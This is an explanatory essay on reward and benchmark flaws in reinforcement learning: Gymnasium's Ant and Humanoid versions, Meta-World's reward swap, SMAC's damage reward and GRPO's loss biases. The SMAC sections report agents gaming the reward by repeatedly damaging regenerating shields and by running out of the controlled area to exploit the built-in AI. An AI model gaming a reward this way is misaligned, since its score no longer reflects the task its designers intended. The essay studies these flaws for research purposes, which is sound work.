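Gymnasium 1.0 introduced version 5 in October 2024. Ant's reward now always includes the contact cost, and the observation again includes the contact forces, except the six values for the ground, which were always zero. The table shows how the task has changed since 2018.

| Task name | Simulator | Contact forces the agent sees | Contact cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-v2, Ant-v3 | before MuJoCo 2.0 | 84 numbers | charged |
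| Ant-v2, Ant-v3 | MuJoCo 2.0 or later | 84 zeros | always 0 |
| Ant-v4, default | MuJoCo 2.1.3 or later | none | not charged |
| Ant-v4, forces switched on | MuJoCo 2.1.3 or later | 84 numbers | charged |
| Ant-v5 | MuJoCo 2.3.3 or later | 78 numbers | charged |

Anyone who used the default settings and an up-to-date simulator therefore trained Ant without a contact cost from 2019 at the latest until 2024.

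Humanoid had the same problem for as long, because a bug in Humanoid-v4 kept its contact cost at zero. The effect is harder to work out because Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* describes the cost in two ways. In the formula, the environment caps the squared force at 10, then multiplies it by 0.0000005, so the cost could subtract at most 0.005 points over a whole episode. In the list of settings, the cap of 10 applies to the cost itself, so it could subtract 10 points in a single step, twice the reward for staying upright. If the second description is right, the missing cost could have been much larger in Humanoid than in Ant.

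The same page also shows that the developers broke the 2016 promise in Gym 0.21, when they slightly changed Humanoid's robot model but kept the names Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3. Farama warns that training results from before and after that release are not comparable.

Version 5 also fixed the reward for being healthy, which earlier versions gave on every step, even when the robot had fallen. By default an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the error added a single extra reward when the robot fell, worth 5 points in Humanoid and 1 point in Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. A robot that stayed up for all 1,000 steps never received the extra reward.

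For a well-trained robot this is even less than the contact cost, but it matters more early in training. A Hopper that falls over on its twentieth step gets 20 points for being upright when it should get 19. The step on which it falls brings the same reward as the earlier ones, so the agent has to learn that falling is bad from the absence of later rewards. In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation reports that the repair leads to faster learning, but gives no figure for this or for the contact cost. The only figure it gives is for removing the constant zeros from the observations of Ant, Humanoid and a related task, which made training 5 to 7% faster.

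Two other errors lasted a long time in popular tasks before they were fixed. Until version 5, Walker2d's left foot had more than twice as much friction as its right foot (1.9 against 0.9). Ant's log sometimes recorded the contact penalty in the entry for the torque penalty, which could have misled even a researcher who checked each part of the reward separately.

### Comparing methods on the same version

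After christopherhesse closed the first report, a user named DanielTakeshi asked whether anyone could still trust papers that had used these tasks with MuJoCo 2.0. Another user, tarod13, answered that comparisons with results from the older simulator were pointless, but methods tested on the same environment were still comparable with each other.

This defence works well for a paper that ran all its methods on one computer setup, because every method then faced the same reward and the same dead inputs, and a difference of up to 39 points applied to all of them. It is weak when a paper copies its baseline scores from earlier work. Suppose one team tests method X on Ant-v2 with MuJoCo 1.5 and reports 5,000 points. A second team tests method Y on Ant-v2 with MuJoCo 2.0, reports 5,030 points, and takes X's score from the first paper. Y appears to win, but no contact cost was subtracted from its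 score, so X may be better. Readers can't tell this from the name Ant-v2, and the second team may not know either.

A lead of 30 points shouldn't convince anyone anyway, since Henderson and colleagues found in a 2018 replication study that the random seed alone can make a much larger difference. The contact cost is therefore unlikely to have reversed any clear result. The dead inputs could have had a larger effect, though its direction isn't obvious. tarod13 thought the task might be harder with less information. Gym's developers later got higher scores without the forces, but the two versions they compared also had different rewards. A method that copes well with many inputs would lose an advantage when 84 of the 111 are always zero, so even a fair comparison under MuJoCo 2.0 might rank methods differently from a fair comparison under MuJoCo 1.5. DanielTakeshi worried about this too, but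 nobody in the three discussions named a published ranking that had changed.

How algorithms rank can depend on which variant of a robot they are tested on. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared variants of Hopper and found that the choice between standard benchmark suites can drastically change how good an algorithm looks. This undermines the idea that a ranking on one variant, however fair, shows which method is better at making robots hop. It isn't evidence about the contact forces, which Gym's Hopper doesn't use.

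Gym could have prevented the confusion by blocking Ant-v2 from running on a simulator that left out the forces. Gymnasium now does something similar with a robot-arm task called Pusher. According to EnvPool, Pusher-v4 stops with an error under MuJoCo 3. This inconveniences users, but it keeps scores from a changed task out of papers.

### Copies and wrappers

The maintainers keep versions 2 and 3 unchanged in a companion library, Gymnasium-Robotics, so that researchers can repeat old experiments. Farama's documentation recommends an older version of mujoco-py for reporting results with contact forces. Several libraries that build on Gymnasium have moved to version 5. MaMuJoCo, in which several agents control one robot, switched in October 2024, according to Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*. Farama Foundation's *mo humanoid*, a Humanoid with separate rewards for speed and effort, also has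 a version 5 with contact forces. The training library SLM Lab used the version 5 tasks for the early 2026 benchmark runs in its *Continuous Benchmark*.

When a library has its own copy of the code, it is harder to tell which version of a task it runs. EnvPool follows versions 4 and 5 and keeps the older names as aliases. It runs them all on MuJoCo 3.6.0, so "Ant-v3" in EnvPool uses a much newer simulator than the original did. EnvPool's documentation also lists 27 observations for Ant-v5, where Gymnasium has 105, and 376 for Humanoid-v5, where Gymnasium has 348. Either the documentation is out of date or the two libraries use the name Ant-v5 for different tasks.

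MushroomRL, another library for reinforcement learning, doesn't match any single version. In *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, the robot still gets the healthy reward on the step on which it falls, although it should get zero according to a comment in the code. In *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, the default setting is correct, but if a user lets episodes continue after a fall, the ant never gets the healthy reward, even when it is upright. The contact cost is off by default, as in version 4. When switched on, it covers only contact between the torso and the floor, so it can't exceed 3 points per episode. The code nevertheless describes this Ant as the one "implemented in Gymnasium".

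Developers have also copied the tasks' quirks. A version of Ant for PyBullet, a rival physics engine, has a similar block of useless numbers in its observations. When a user complained in *AntMuJoCoEnv-v0 contains many unnecessary states*, the developer explained that the observations were meant to be the same size as the MuJoCo originals. The library s4nnc has its own Ant, and its documentation on libnnc's website repeats the warning about contact forces from Gym's Ant page word for word, including a mistaken reference to "previous Humanoid versions".

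### The AntMaze reward that was always zero

In AntMaze, the ant has to find its way through a maze to a goal. Gymnasium-Robotics added its own version in January 2023, adapted from an older collection called D4RL. In one mode, the episode continues when the ant reaches the goal, and the goal moves somewhere else. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*, the program moved the goal before calculating the reward. The ant was then no longer at the goal, so it got zero reward even when it had succeeded.

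The maintainers fixed this on 18 September 2023 by swapping the two steps. They also corrected a distance check that had let some episodes start with the ant already at the goal. This time they kept the promise of 2016 and raised the version number to AntMaze-v4. Only four months earlier, they had replaced the robot model and removed two tasks in a simulated kitchen without changing its name, FrankaKitchen-v1. (Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, got a whole new reward function under its old name.)

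The AntMaze error removed the whole reward, so it was far worse than the missing contact cost, but it lasted about eight months at most. An agent that always gets zero reward learns nothing, and its user will soon look for the reason. An ant without a contact cost, however, still learns to run and even scores slightly higher.

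## Robot manipulation: the Meta-World reward that changed under one name

The change to Ant's reward was worth at most 39 points out of several thousand. Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, changed much more in 2021, when its developers replaced the reward functions of all 50 tasks but kept the benchmark's name. Another team later trained the same method with both sets of rewards on a ten-task set. The method succeeded in 71% of attempts with the old rewards and 85% with the new ones. A difference that large can easily decide which of two methods looks better.

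### Fifty tasks and one success rate

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) presented 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm to test whether a single policy could learn many skills. The arm works at a table on tasks such as opening a door, pushing a puck to a target and inserting a peg into a hole. In the multi-task sets MT10 and MT50, an agent trains on 10 or 50 tasks at once, with a label identifying the current task, and is tested on the same tasks. In the meta-learning sets ML10 and ML45, it trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has to learn five new ones from a few attempts.

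The benchmark's score is the success rate averaged over all tasks. An attempt generally succeeds if the object ends up close enough to its goal. The reward function is used only to guide training, not to compute the score.

A success rate of 70% looks the same whichever reward the agent trained on, so a new reward function is harder to notice in Meta-World than in Ant, where papers report the return itself.

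### The first reward and the second

The developers wrote the first reward function for a single task, picking up an object and placing it behind a wall. It rewarded the arm for a fixed sequence of steps: move above the object, go down, close the gripper, lift the object high enough to clear the wall, carry it over the goal, and lower it. For the other tasks, they removed the steps that didn't apply. In plain pick-and-place, the reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 points per time step on success.

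McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+* why this reward had to be replaced. Three of the paper's twelve authors, Yu, He and Julian, also worked on the original. On some tasks, an agent could keep optimising the reward without ever reaching a high success rate. The size of the rewards also differed between tasks. Yu and colleagues had warned in 2019 that such differences make an agent favour the tasks with the largest rewards, but they believed their own rewards were similar in size.

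The problem with scale arises because many of these agents train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come, and training reduces the square of its errors. Suppose one task gives up to 1,200 points per step and another up to 12. If the critic's prediction for a step is off by 10% of the maximum in both, the squared errors are 14,400 and 1.44, so the first task counts 10,000 times as much as the second.

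The second reward function stays between 0 and 10 on every task. Its designers broke each task down into conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the object", and gave each condition a value between 0 and 1 for how nearly the robot meets it. To require two conditions at once, they combined the values a and b with a formula called the Hamacher product,

H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab)

and multiplied the result by 10. Take a task with just two conditions, at 0.5 and 0.2. The product is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, so the reward is 1.7 points. Once the robot fully meets the first condition, a is 1 and the formula reduces to b, so the reward is 2 points and depends only on what is left to do. The designers liked this property because the reward then doesn't push the arm into any particular movement. With the new rewards, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reached a success rate of about 90% on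 at least 45 of the 50 tasks when it trained on each one separately.

### What users heard about the change

McLean and colleagues complain of "numerous undocumented changes" to Meta-World. That is a little harsh on the redesign of all 50 reward functions, which the Meta-World team listed first among the major changes in its launch notice for version 2. The notice included plots in which scores on MT10 and ML10 went up, and it advised users to rerun their baselines instead of relying on published curves. But the team had quietly released the new rewards in the public code in March, and many people had been using them since then. The team admitted it had no regular release schedule.

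Gym's developers promised in 2016 to rename any task that changed, and Meta-World's team followed that practice for single tasks, changing v1 to v2 in their names. But most papers report results on sets of tasks, and the sets MT10 and MT50 had no version number. The team also published its new benchmark results as an update to the 2019 paper, under the same title, so a citation of *Meta-World* could refer to either reward.

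Other parts of the benchmark changed as well. The objects and goals in MT10 and MT50 had fixed positions in 2019, but their positions vary in the current version. The agent's observation has grown from 9 numbers to 39. The list of ten tasks also differs between papers. The 2019 paper's list includes opening a box but not closing a window, which is on the list in a 2022 paper.

### The rerun under both rewards

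McLean and colleagues reimplemented several multi-task methods and trained each with both reward functions. Three of them appear in the main comparison. Soft Modularization divides a network into modules and learns how to mix them for each task. PaCo builds each task's network from a shared set of parameter vectors. MOORE trains several "expert" networks and forces them to represent the situation differently.

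Each method had ten training runs with different random seeds and 50 test episodes per task, one for each goal position. The reported score is the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. An appendix to the paper lists the reward used for each published score.

| Method | Set | Published score | Reward behind it | Rerun, first reward | Rerun, second reward |
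|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | MT10 | 71.8 | first | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | MT10 | 85.4 | second | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | MT10 | 88.7 | second | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| Soft Modularization | MT50 | 61.0 | first | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | MT50 | 57.3 | second | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | MT50 | 72.9 | second | 61.2 | 65.3 |

On MT10, the published scores put MOORE 16.9 points ahead of Soft Modularization. But training Soft Modularization on the second reward, which MOORE used, raises its score by 13.5 points. The lead shrinks by another 5.1 points because MOORE's rerun scores 5.5 points below its published result, while Soft Modularization's rerun scores only 0.4 below. These changes total 18.6 points and put Soft Modularization 1.7 points ahead, which is a tie given that MOORE's original ten runs had a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

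On MT50, the published lead is 11.9 points. The second reward raises Soft Modularization's score by 5.2 points. The shortfall in the reruns, which is unrelated to the reward, accounts for 7.2 points and so removes most of the lead.

The two Soft Modularization rows are the best evidence in the table. The rerun matches the published score to within half a point on both sets with the first reward, but the same code scores 13.5 and 5.2 points higher with the second. This shows that scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even if the rerun of MOORE is set aside.

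The reason the second reward works better is less certain. McLean and colleagues think the critic predicts better when rewards are similar in size across tasks, and they show that its loss is much lower with the second reward. But smaller rewards would lower the loss even if the critic predicted no better. The two reward functions also differ in which behavior they reward, and the experiment doesn't separate this difference from the difference in scale. Training on the first reward, scaled down to the range of the second, would have helped to separate them.

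### Where the published scores came from

The table caption in *Meta-World+* attributes all the published scores to the paper that introduced MOORE, but this is wrong for Soft Modularization. In the MOORE paper, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (2023), Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo give Soft Modularization 63.0 on MT10, not 71.8, and no score on MT50. The appendix to *Meta-World+* credits 71.8 and 61.0 to the paper that introduced Soft Modularization, Yang, Xu and colleagues' *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* (2020), which predates the second reward by about a year.

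Hendawy and colleagues copied all their Meta-World baseline scores, including the 63.0, from *PaCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). A footnote in *PaCo* explains that earlier papers used the first version of Meta-World, fixed goals, or both, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues reran the older methods on version 2. Every score in the MOORE paper's comparison therefore comes from version 2, and the paper doesn't contain the mistake that *Meta-World+* cites it for.

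The mistake is still easy to make. An author who takes each method's score from the paper that introduced it gets 71.8 for Soft Modularization and 88.7 for MOORE. Both are labelled as success rates on MT10, and the numbers don't show that the rewards differ. Looking up the benchmark might not help, because Hendawy and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for it, and that paper describes the first reward. McLean and colleagues write that researchers commonly compare these methods incorrectly, but their table names only the MOORE paper as an example.

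Sun and colleagues got the copied score of 63.0 for Soft Modularization with the second reward, but McLean and colleagues got 84.9 running the same method on what should be the same version. This 21.9-point gap is larger than the effect of changing the reward, and different code and tuning are the likely causes. Hendawy and colleagues copied the lower score, so MOORE leads Soft Modularization by 25.7 points in their table. Although this comparison used the right version of the reward, it gave MOORE a bigger lead than the comparison that mixed versions.

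McLean and colleagues conclude that researchers should run their own baselines, but this takes a lot of computing time. They report about 6 hours for MT10 and 25 hours for MT50 on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. If that is the time for one run, ten runs of one baseline on MT50 take more than ten days on a single A100, and the MOORE paper compares its method with four baselines on MT50. A rerun is also not always better than a copied score, as the 63.0 shows. A rerun is more convincing if it first reproduces the original score under the original reward, as the rerun of Soft Modularization did.

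### What the reruns leave open

The rerun of MOORE on MT50 has two scores. The score in the main table is 65.3 with the second reward, half a point behind Soft Modularization. The score in the appendix is 72.0, which would put MOORE 6.2 points ahead and almost level with its published score. The main text describes the two methods as on par, which fits the lower score, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The results are therefore too uncertain to show which method is better at 50 tasks.

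The PaCo paper also reports two scores on MT10, 85.4 in the main table and 71.6 in the appendix. The higher score is for the full method. The lower one is for a version without two steps that stop a task from disrupting the others when its loss explodes, and it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. McLean and colleagues count their 73.6 as a successful replication, but it replicates only the simpler version's score. If that is the version they ran, their comparison is unfair to PaCo.

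They couldn't reproduce PCGrad at all. This method looks for tasks whose updates to the network conflict and removes the conflicting part. Its published scores are 90 on MT10 and 70 on MT50, and the reruns with the first reward reached 70.5 and 45.8. McLean and colleagues point out that another team had got similar results in 2021, and they suspect that the original experiments used a very early Meta-World that no longer exists. In that case there were at least three versions behind the published scores, and nobody can now check the first. (Even so, PCGrad and Soft Modularization, both from 2020, were the two best methods on MT10 in the reruns with either reward.)

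Some results hardly depended on the reward. McLean and colleagues also tested two meta-learning methods, MAML and RL², on ML10 and ML45. MAML, which looks for a starting point from which a few updates are enough to learn a new task, did equally well with both rewards. RL² did about as well as MAML with the second reward and much worse with the first. It receives the raw reward as part of its input, so very large values probably disrupt its training. MAML doesn't receive the reward this way. Both methods estimate future reward with a simple formula refitted at every update, which is less affected by large numbers than a critic network is. An old MAML score may therefore still be usable, but a researcher would have to run the comparison to find out.

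### Warnings in footnotes and appendices

Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) had noticed this before Sun and colleagues did. In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, they tested a new kind of network on ML1, a single-task set, and on ML45. Their baselines scored differently from those in the original Meta-World paper, and in an appendix they attribute the difference to the new reward function. They link to the GitHub discussion where users had reported problems with the old one, and to the code change that followed.

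The change didn't affect their own comparison, because they trained the standard network and the new one on the same version. They needed the explanation only for readers who might wonder why the scores didn't match the original ones. Another researcher could use the paper's method or copy its results without opening the appendix, and could do the same with the PaCo paper without reading its footnote. By 2022, anyone who read the launch notice or either paper closely could have known about the change, but the tables that people copied from had no column for the version.

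### Both rewards in one library

McLean and colleagues kept both existing reward functions in their release rather than write a third, which would have created another set of scores. Users choose between the two with a setting called reward_func_version, so researchers can test an old method and a new one on the same reward. Choosing the old reward doesn't fully restore the 2019 benchmark, though, because it now runs with the current, larger observations.

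Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, a page in the benchmark's documentation, also gives a rule for reading older papers. Results on tasks whose names end in v1 use the first reward, and results on v2 tasks use the second. The rule doesn't help with a paper that mentions only MT10.

The task name doesn't identify the reward in new papers either. Task names in the current library end in v3, but a task such as reach-v3 can run with either version of the reward. The task sets are still called MT10 and MT50, with no version number. Authors therefore have to state the reward version separately, and it is unclear how many papers from 2026 do.

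## StarCraft battles: a reward for damage that heals

Meta-World papers report a success rate for agents trained on a reward function, so readers can't see when the reward changes. Work on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, also uses different measures for training and reporting. Agents train on points for damaging the enemy, while most papers report how often the agents win. Some enemies have shields that grow back, so a team can collect points by damaging the same shields repeatedly instead of winning.

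### Fourteen battles with one reward

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) observed in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC) that researchers who trained teams of agents often invented their own test, which could be too simple or tuned to the method they were proposing. SMAC instead offers 14 shared battles. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit, while the game's built-in AI controls the other side. A battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents.

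The aim is to win as often as possible, but a reward only for winning would be sparse, so the default reward also includes points for damage and kills. Samvelyan and colleagues encouraged researchers to use this default in every battle to keep comparisons fair.

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) rebuilt SMAC without the StarCraft II game in *SMAClite*, and they spell out the default values. Over a whole battle, the return is

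return = 20 × (D + 10K + 200W) / (H + 10N + 200)

Here D is the number of health and shield points the agents remove, K is the number of enemies they kill, and W is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. H is the enemies' total health and shields at the start, and N is the number of enemies. The division should cap the return at 20, but the cap holds only if the team can remove each point only once.

In six of the 14 battles, the enemies are Protoss, one of the game's three races, whose units have shields on top of their health. Attackers have to bring down the shield first, and it grows back if the unit takes no damage for a while. In four more battles the enemies are Zerg, which slowly regain health, and in one a Medivac heals the enemy soldiers. Only the three battles against marines alone have no enemy healing. Samvelyan and colleagues mention shield regeneration when they describe what the agents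 observe, but not when they describe the reward.

### Points for letting the enemy recover

*UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes in an appendix how SMAC's code can reward agents when enemies recover, as well as when they take damage. At each step, the code adds up how much health and shield the enemy team has lost since the last step, plus 10 for each kill. The sum is negative if the enemies have regained more than they lost, so the code takes the absolute value to keep the reward positive. For example, if five enemies regain 10 shield points each while nobody is shooting, the sum is −50 and the agents get 50 points (before scaling).

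In an invented battle, a team faces five enemies, each with 100 health points and 50 shield points. The denominator is 750 + 50 + 200 = 1,000, so each point adds 0.02 to the return, and a team that wins quickly gets 20. Another team repeatedly shoots down all five shields, removing 250 points, and retreats until they have fully regenerated. The table shows the return under three ways of handling regeneration.

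| What the team does | Regeneration ignored | Absolute value | Regeneration subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins quickly | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Plays four rounds, then runs out of time | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Plays four rounds, then wins | 40 | 60 | 20 |

If the code ignored regeneration, four rounds of pointless shooting would earn as much reward as a victory. With the absolute value, they earn twice as much. Subtracting what the enemies regain removes the incentive, because the total damage reward is then the enemies' health and shields at the start minus those at the end, regardless of any changes in between.

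Discounting partly counteracts the exploit. Samvelyan and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per step. Suppose the five shields are down and need 30 steps to recover, and treat each attack as instantaneous. Killing everyone now is worth 750 points. Waiting is worth more, about 955 points, of which 215 come from the recovery and 740 from the delayed victory. This advantage disappears if the recovery takes more than about 57 steps. If the code ignored regeneration, waiting 30 steps would bring only the 740 points, slightly less than finishing at once. The absolute value can therefore make the exploit worthwhile when a reward for damage alone would not.

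SMAC's reward has a design flaw because it rewards damage that heals. Its use of the absolute value is better described as an implementation flaw, since the described reward is for damage but the code also rewards healing.

### The exploit and its patch

Agents did find the exploit. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues, for their 2026 collection, that teams that could have killed Protoss units would instead let them recover their shields and then damage them again, repeatedly. The account is first-hand, although it comes seven years after the benchmark's release and doesn't name a battle or give any figures.

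Dharna and colleagues mention a patch without saying what it changed. Either way, the default reward still rewarded regeneration. Gupta and colleagues described the absolute value two years after SMAC's release, and they are unlikely to have misread the code, since Shimon Whiteson worked on both their paper and the SMAC paper. Michalski and colleagues warned in 2023 that returns can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. The SMAC team may have patched an early version before the release and left the absolute value in from that repair, but this is a guess.

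Users noticed the flaw too. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, a copy of the project's bug reports and proposed changes, includes a report called "Bug in Reward function" and a change called "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". Both were still open more than three years after users submitted them.

WhiRL, the Oxford laboratory behind the benchmark, warns users on the project's front page, *SMAC*, that results are not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II and that they mustn't compare new results with the runs from the 2019 paper. The page has no warning about the reward.

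### What the win rate protects

Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and had the agents fight 32 battles without random exploration. They defined the win rate as the share of these battles in which the agents killed every enemy within the time limit, and recommended reporting the median across several training runs.

A team that keeps damaging shields as they recharge until time runs out gets a win rate of zero, however high its return. So a paper's report that one method wins more often than another can still be true despite the flaw in the reward.

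But like the arrivals that some driving papers report instead of returns, the win rate can't show whether the reward or the learning method is to blame when a team runs out of time. A team that farms shields for a while and then wins also gets the same score as one that wins at once.

Publishing the return as well would help only a little. In a battle called 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which have to get close to attack. The Stalkers can win only by repeatedly retreating and shooting, which Samvelyan and colleagues say takes at least 100 steps. The Zealots' shields can grow back during the chase, so even a team that plays well may finish with a return above 20. Someone has to watch the battle to tell good play from farming.

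Watching the agents also exposed a fault that would have looked like improvement in a table of win rates. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments that didn't use the shaped reward, in which the reward rose as hoped. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them, which handed their units back to the game's built-in AI, and that AI fought fairly well. The designers fixed this by changing what happens at the boundary.

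Michalski and colleagues compared algorithms on SMAClite by return rather than win rate, and concluded that the ranking is the same as on SMAC. A team can overtake another on return by letting its enemies recover. They also examined the agents' tactics case by case, which makes it less likely that this farming explains their results.

### Results under other rewards

An optional SMAC setting removes the absolute value, so the reward falls when enemies recover. Gupta and colleagues trained two standard methods with this setting, VDN and QMIX, which combine the agents' estimates of future reward into one for the team. In one variant, they also set the penalty for the agents' own losses to zero, so the reward differed from the default only in how it treated regeneration.

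Removing the absolute value made little difference to performance on most maps, but improved it on some. Gupta and colleagues suspect that rewarding agents for the enemy's recovery had disrupted their learning. This is the best evidence of how much harm the fault did, and it suggests that the harm was real but limited.

The default reward also has no penalty for losing one's own units, and this had a larger effect. According to Gupta and colleagues, the designers left the penalty out deliberately, with QMIX in mind. A penalty makes teamwork harder to learn, because an agent that attacks while its teammates are still moving at random gets hurt and may learn to avoid attacks that would succeed if everyone joined in.

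When the reward counted the agents' own losses half as much as the enemy's, VDN and QMIX won almost every battle on the maps shown and learned slightly faster than UneVEn, Gupta and colleagues' method. When it counted both sides' losses equally, VDN and QMIX failed on many maps and UneVEn did better. Gupta and colleagues had an interest in finding tasks on which the older methods fail, but the comparison shows that the choice of reward can decide which method has the higher win rate.

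### Winning without looking

*SMACv2* (2022) describes a different flaw, in the battles rather than the reward. SMAC is supposed to test whether agents can coordinate when each sees only part of the field. But a policy that receives only the number of the current time step can win a non-trivial share of games in many battles. Such a policy can't react to the enemy, but it can still win because the battles have so little randomness that a sequence of moves that worked once will probably work again.

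This weakens the win rate as evidence in a way that the shield fault doesn't. The wins are real, but they don't prove that the agents used what they saw. Samvelyan and colleagues had found that agents needed a memory of earlier observations to learn the long retreat in 3s_vs_5z, but this doesn't show that the content of those observations mattered, because a memory also lets an agent track how much time has passed.

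The finding doesn't mean that blind policies match the best methods, which had near-perfect win rates by 2022. To make observations matter, *SMACv2* generates battles procedurally and tests agents on ones they didn't see in training.

### Papers that reused the reward

The default reward spread with PyMARL, the training software that Samvelyan and colleagues released alongside SMAC. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that its dense reward follows PyMARL's standard one. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) restates the rule as a reward for total damage, plus 10 points per kill and 200 for a win, and *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same bonuses.

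Two more papers, *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022) and *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), add that scaling keeps the highest possible return at around 20. This is wrong for any battle in which the enemies can recover. None of the five papers mentions regeneration or the absolute value when describing the reward, so a reader who checked the description would find nothing odd except the reward for damage.

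These five papers show that the reward was still in use six years after its release, but not how common it was. Citing SMAC doesn't show which reward a paper used, because some researchers wrote their own. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, gave agents one point for reducing an enemy's health, subtracted one when their own health fell, and added 200 for a win. It lists no deduction for an enemy that recovers.

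## Language-model training: loss formulas copied between libraries

SMAC's default reward spread with the software that researchers used for training. Language-model training has a similar case, but the flaw is in the loss, which can distort training even if every score is right. One of the most popular losses, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), weights answers in a way that doesn't match the goal of maximising the average score. Its penalty for drifting away from an earlier model can also pull the model back much too strongly or too weakly.

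### From scores to updates

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on a model for mathematics. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each gets a score. Training then raises the probability of the answers that score above the group average and lowers the probability of the others. PPO, the older standard method, compares each answer with the prediction of a critic network about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory the critic would need.

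Training maximises the objective J (the loss is −J):

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ( min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢₜ ) ]

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

G is the number of answers in the group, Rᵢ is the score of answer i, and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aᵢ, the advantage, is positive if answer i scores above the group average. ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The min and clip parts stop an update from pushing that ratio much beyond 1 ± ε. Dᵢₜ is the drift penalty, and β sets its weight.

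DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and updated the model only once per batch, so ρ is 1 and the clipping has no effect. Apart from the drift penalty, the loss then weights each token's gradient in proportion to Aᵢ/|oᵢ|.

### Division by answer length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared this push with the one that raises the average score. A standard result gives the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, as

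∇E[R] = E[ (R − b) Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ) ]

where π(oₜ) is the model's probability for token t and b is a baseline such as the group average. (The group average includes the answer's own score, but this only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor.) Neither the answer's length nor the standard deviation appears in this formula.

Suppose the model writes two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and both have an advantage of −1. GRPO penalises each token of the short answer by 0.01 and each token of the long one by 0.001. This biases the model towards longer answers when it is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

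Answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that the GRPO loss may explain some of the growth. They trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which leaves out the divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation of rewards. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the score gains slowed. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter. A small Llama model showed a similar difference.

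Accuracy was about the same either way, so the benefit was mainly less computation. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues also didn't retrain DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so it is unknown how much of its growth came from the loss.

### Division by the standard deviation

If answers score 1 or 0 and a fraction p of the group is right, the standard deviation of the scores is √(p(1 − p)). The table shows the effect of dividing by it for a group of eight answers.

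| Right answers | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer, before → after | Advantage of a wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.875 → 2.65 | −0.125 → −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 → −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.125 → 0.38 | −0.875 → −2.65 |

The division triples the advantages in the first group and doubles them in the second, so the hard question gains half as much weight again relative to the middling one. The same happens with a very easy question. With 64 answers and only one right, the multiplier is 8. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. (If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.)

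Whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's scores is a fault depends on the goal. If p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, then in a large group the division turns the gradient of p into ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO then maximises the average of that function instead of the average score. The function still rises with p, but it gives extra credit for progress on questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves, which somebody might well want. The division also doesn't make hard questions dominate training. After it, the average size of an advantage is 0.66 in a group with 1 correct answer out of 8, against 1 in a group with 4 correct. Without the division, the figures are 0.22 and 0.5.

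The debate over whether to divide by the group's standard deviation continues. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates three rival losses through that standard deviation and cites a paper called *Why GRPO needs normalization*. According to *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a popular implementation, leaving out the division has a practical drawback because the size of the updates then depends on the raw scale of the scores.

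### Five codebases with the same length bias

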